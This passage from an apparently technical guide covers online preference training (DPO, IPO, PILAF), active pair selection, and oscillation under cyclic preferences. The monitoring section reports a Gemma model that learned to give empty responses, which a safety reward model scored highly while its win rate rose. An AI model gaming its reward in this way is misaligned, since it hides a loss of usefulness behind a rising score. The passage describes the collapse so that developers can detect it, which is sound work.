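The bound shrinks by a constant factor at each step with uniform sampling (linear convergence), while the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step with either mixture (quadratic convergence). Shi and colleagues also construct a case with three responses in which uniform sampling can't converge faster than linearly. As in PILAF, the tilts help because they cancel the curvature of the logistic function.

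Noise removes most of this advantage. With noisy gradients, the mixtures are only guaranteed to reach an error of 14 times the noise scale, and only if that scale is below 1/576. A language model trained on small batches is far from meeting this condition, and its responses share parameters. The rates are a good argument for the shape of the sampler, but they don't predict training time.

Experiments support this. Shi and colleagues ran three rounds of training on two datasets, using the same reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the results. On Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, the win rate against the reference model was 73.3% for DPO with pairs from the reference, 78.3% with plain on-policy pairs and 80.7% with the tilted mixture. On a set of general prompts, the corresponding win rates were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%. Moving to on-policy pairs accounted for 5.0 of the 7.4 points gained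 on the first dataset and 4.5 of the 5.4 gained on the second. The remaining 0.9 points on the second dataset are within the variation between training runs.

### Picking pairs after generating them

PILAF changes how the model generates responses. A developer could instead sample many responses in the usual way and label only the most useful pairs, which is called active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares one such rule with random choice in online DPO. The rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are most varied, measured by entropy, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5.

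Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random selection. On general instructions, with GPT-5 as judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 54.7% of comparisons with its starting point after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. On harmlessness, with a strong reward model as judge, a smaller Qwen model won 60.9% after random selection and 61.5% after active selection. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

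Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model, random selection lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points, while active selection left it unchanged. The large average loss reflects collapses in some of the three runs. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, but their results on general instructions make this doubtful. There, with the weak reward model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 9.4 points on average under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection.

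This result doesn't contradict PILAF. PILAF samples widely separated pairs just often enough to offset the logistic curve, while the active rule labels only the pairs with the widest gaps. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, and a method that also selects for variety among the pairs might do better. But plain on-policy sampling already provides most of the gain in Shi and colleagues' experiments, so choosing randomly among those samples is a sensible default, and any more complex rule has to improve on it enough to justify the extra work.

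### Repeated rounds when preferences conflict

All of these samplers assume a true reward. Chen and colleagues study what happens without one, mainly for IPO, whose optimum has a simple formula for any preferences. Their β is an inverse temperature, so the formulas here replace it with 1/β to keep the usual meaning. If μ is the distribution of the sampled responses and w_μ(y) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from μ, the IPO optimum is

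π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w_μ(y)/β).

Changing μ changes the win rates and can reverse their order. Suppose A beats each of B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is preferred to both, but if μ samples the three responses equally often, B's average win rate is 63% and A's is only 53%, because B beats C much more often than A does. With a uniform reference, IPO ranks A first only if C makes up less than one ninth of the samples.

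Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution always puts such a head-to-head winner first, but a distribution chosen for the particular preferences can. Sampling the better responses more often tends to help. Any sampler preserves the order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C, A beats C at least as often as either of those happens. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. Even then, sampling more of the better responses can widen the gaps between them and make the policy less varied.

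In repeated training, μ depends on the policy. Chen and colleagues describe each round with two settings, λ and α. A share λ of the responses comes from the current policy π_t, and the rest come from a fixed source. The reference for the round is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), so it stays at π_ref when α = 0 and is replaced by π_t when α = 1.

Cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate. If A is common and C beats A, C gains probability in the next round. B beats C, so B gains next, and then A again. Suppose that three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and that π_ref and the fixed source are both uniform. A uniform policy then stays where it is, but a policy that starts close to uniform keeps circling if

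α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

When each response beats the next 73% of the time and all samples are on-policy, the policy oscillates under a fixed reference if β is below about 0.13. At α = 0.9, this threshold rises to about 0.31. With a fully refreshed reference and any on-policy sampling, the policy oscillates at every β.

Strongly transitive preferences lead to collapse instead. With α = 1, the policy eventually produces only the top response, as in the algebra for a fixed reward. With α below 1, it keeps some variety but becomes more concentrated as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. For an ordinary reward, the same partial refreshing settles at temperature β(1 − α), so α = 0.9 effectively divides β by ten. Chen and colleagues add that a more diverse reference can't prevent the concentration in the long run.

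They also prove that the policy converges to a single stable distribution, whatever the preferences, if

α + (λ/(2β)) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1.

Here P is the table of win probabilities, and the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix P − ½ can stretch a vector. In the 73% cycle the norm is 0.40, so fully on-policy training with a fixed reference is certain to settle if β is above 0.2. If half the samples come from a fixed source, it is certain to settle if β is above 0.1. At α = 0.5 with fully on-policy samples, the condition requires β above 0.4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it becomes very strict when there are many responses.

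Chen and colleagues checked the theory on HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators scored responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and turned the score difference into a preference. This gave 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with strongly transitive preferences. Over 3,000 rounds, raising α or 1/β increased oscillation in the cyclic sets and reduced variety in the strongly transitive ones. These rounds applied the formula directly to four probabilities, without training a language model, and the random choice of quality helped create the cycles. The results illustrate the dynamics well, but they do not show how often real training oscillates. They also found similar behaviour for DPO.

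### What to monitor between rounds

The labelling model's win rate can keep rising while the responses get worse. Oh and colleagues measured the Gemma model's responses to 16 prompts as it trained on harmlessness with the safety reward model.

| Training step | Average length (characters) | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | – |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | – |
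| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | – |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

The model learned to give empty responses, which the reward model scored highly because they are harmless. Reading a handful of responses at step 200 would have revealed the problem. Response length, the share of empty or repeated responses, and accuracy on a few standard benchmarks are easy to record every round. Repeating the run with another random seed takes more compute, but it can be worthwhile because some of these collapses occurred in only one run out of several.

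The same record should include the KL divergence from the original supervised model, measured on the current policy's own responses. If the divergence keeps growing but the responses don't improve according to a judge that wasn't used in the labelling, further rounds are probably doing harm. In Fu and Xue's noisy run, using such a judge to decide when to stop would have ended training after the second round.

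The labelling model needs checking too. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the data the preference model was trained on. A small set of fresh human comparisons in each round would show whether the labels are still good enough, and could also be used to retrain the labelling model.

The developer should compare each new policy with several older ones, including the supervised model. If preferences are cyclic, each policy may beat the one before it even as the sequence returns to earlier behaviour. A sign of this is a policy that beats its predecessor but loses to the policy from three rounds earlier. The developer can then keep the reference fixed, raise β or mix in responses from a fixed source.
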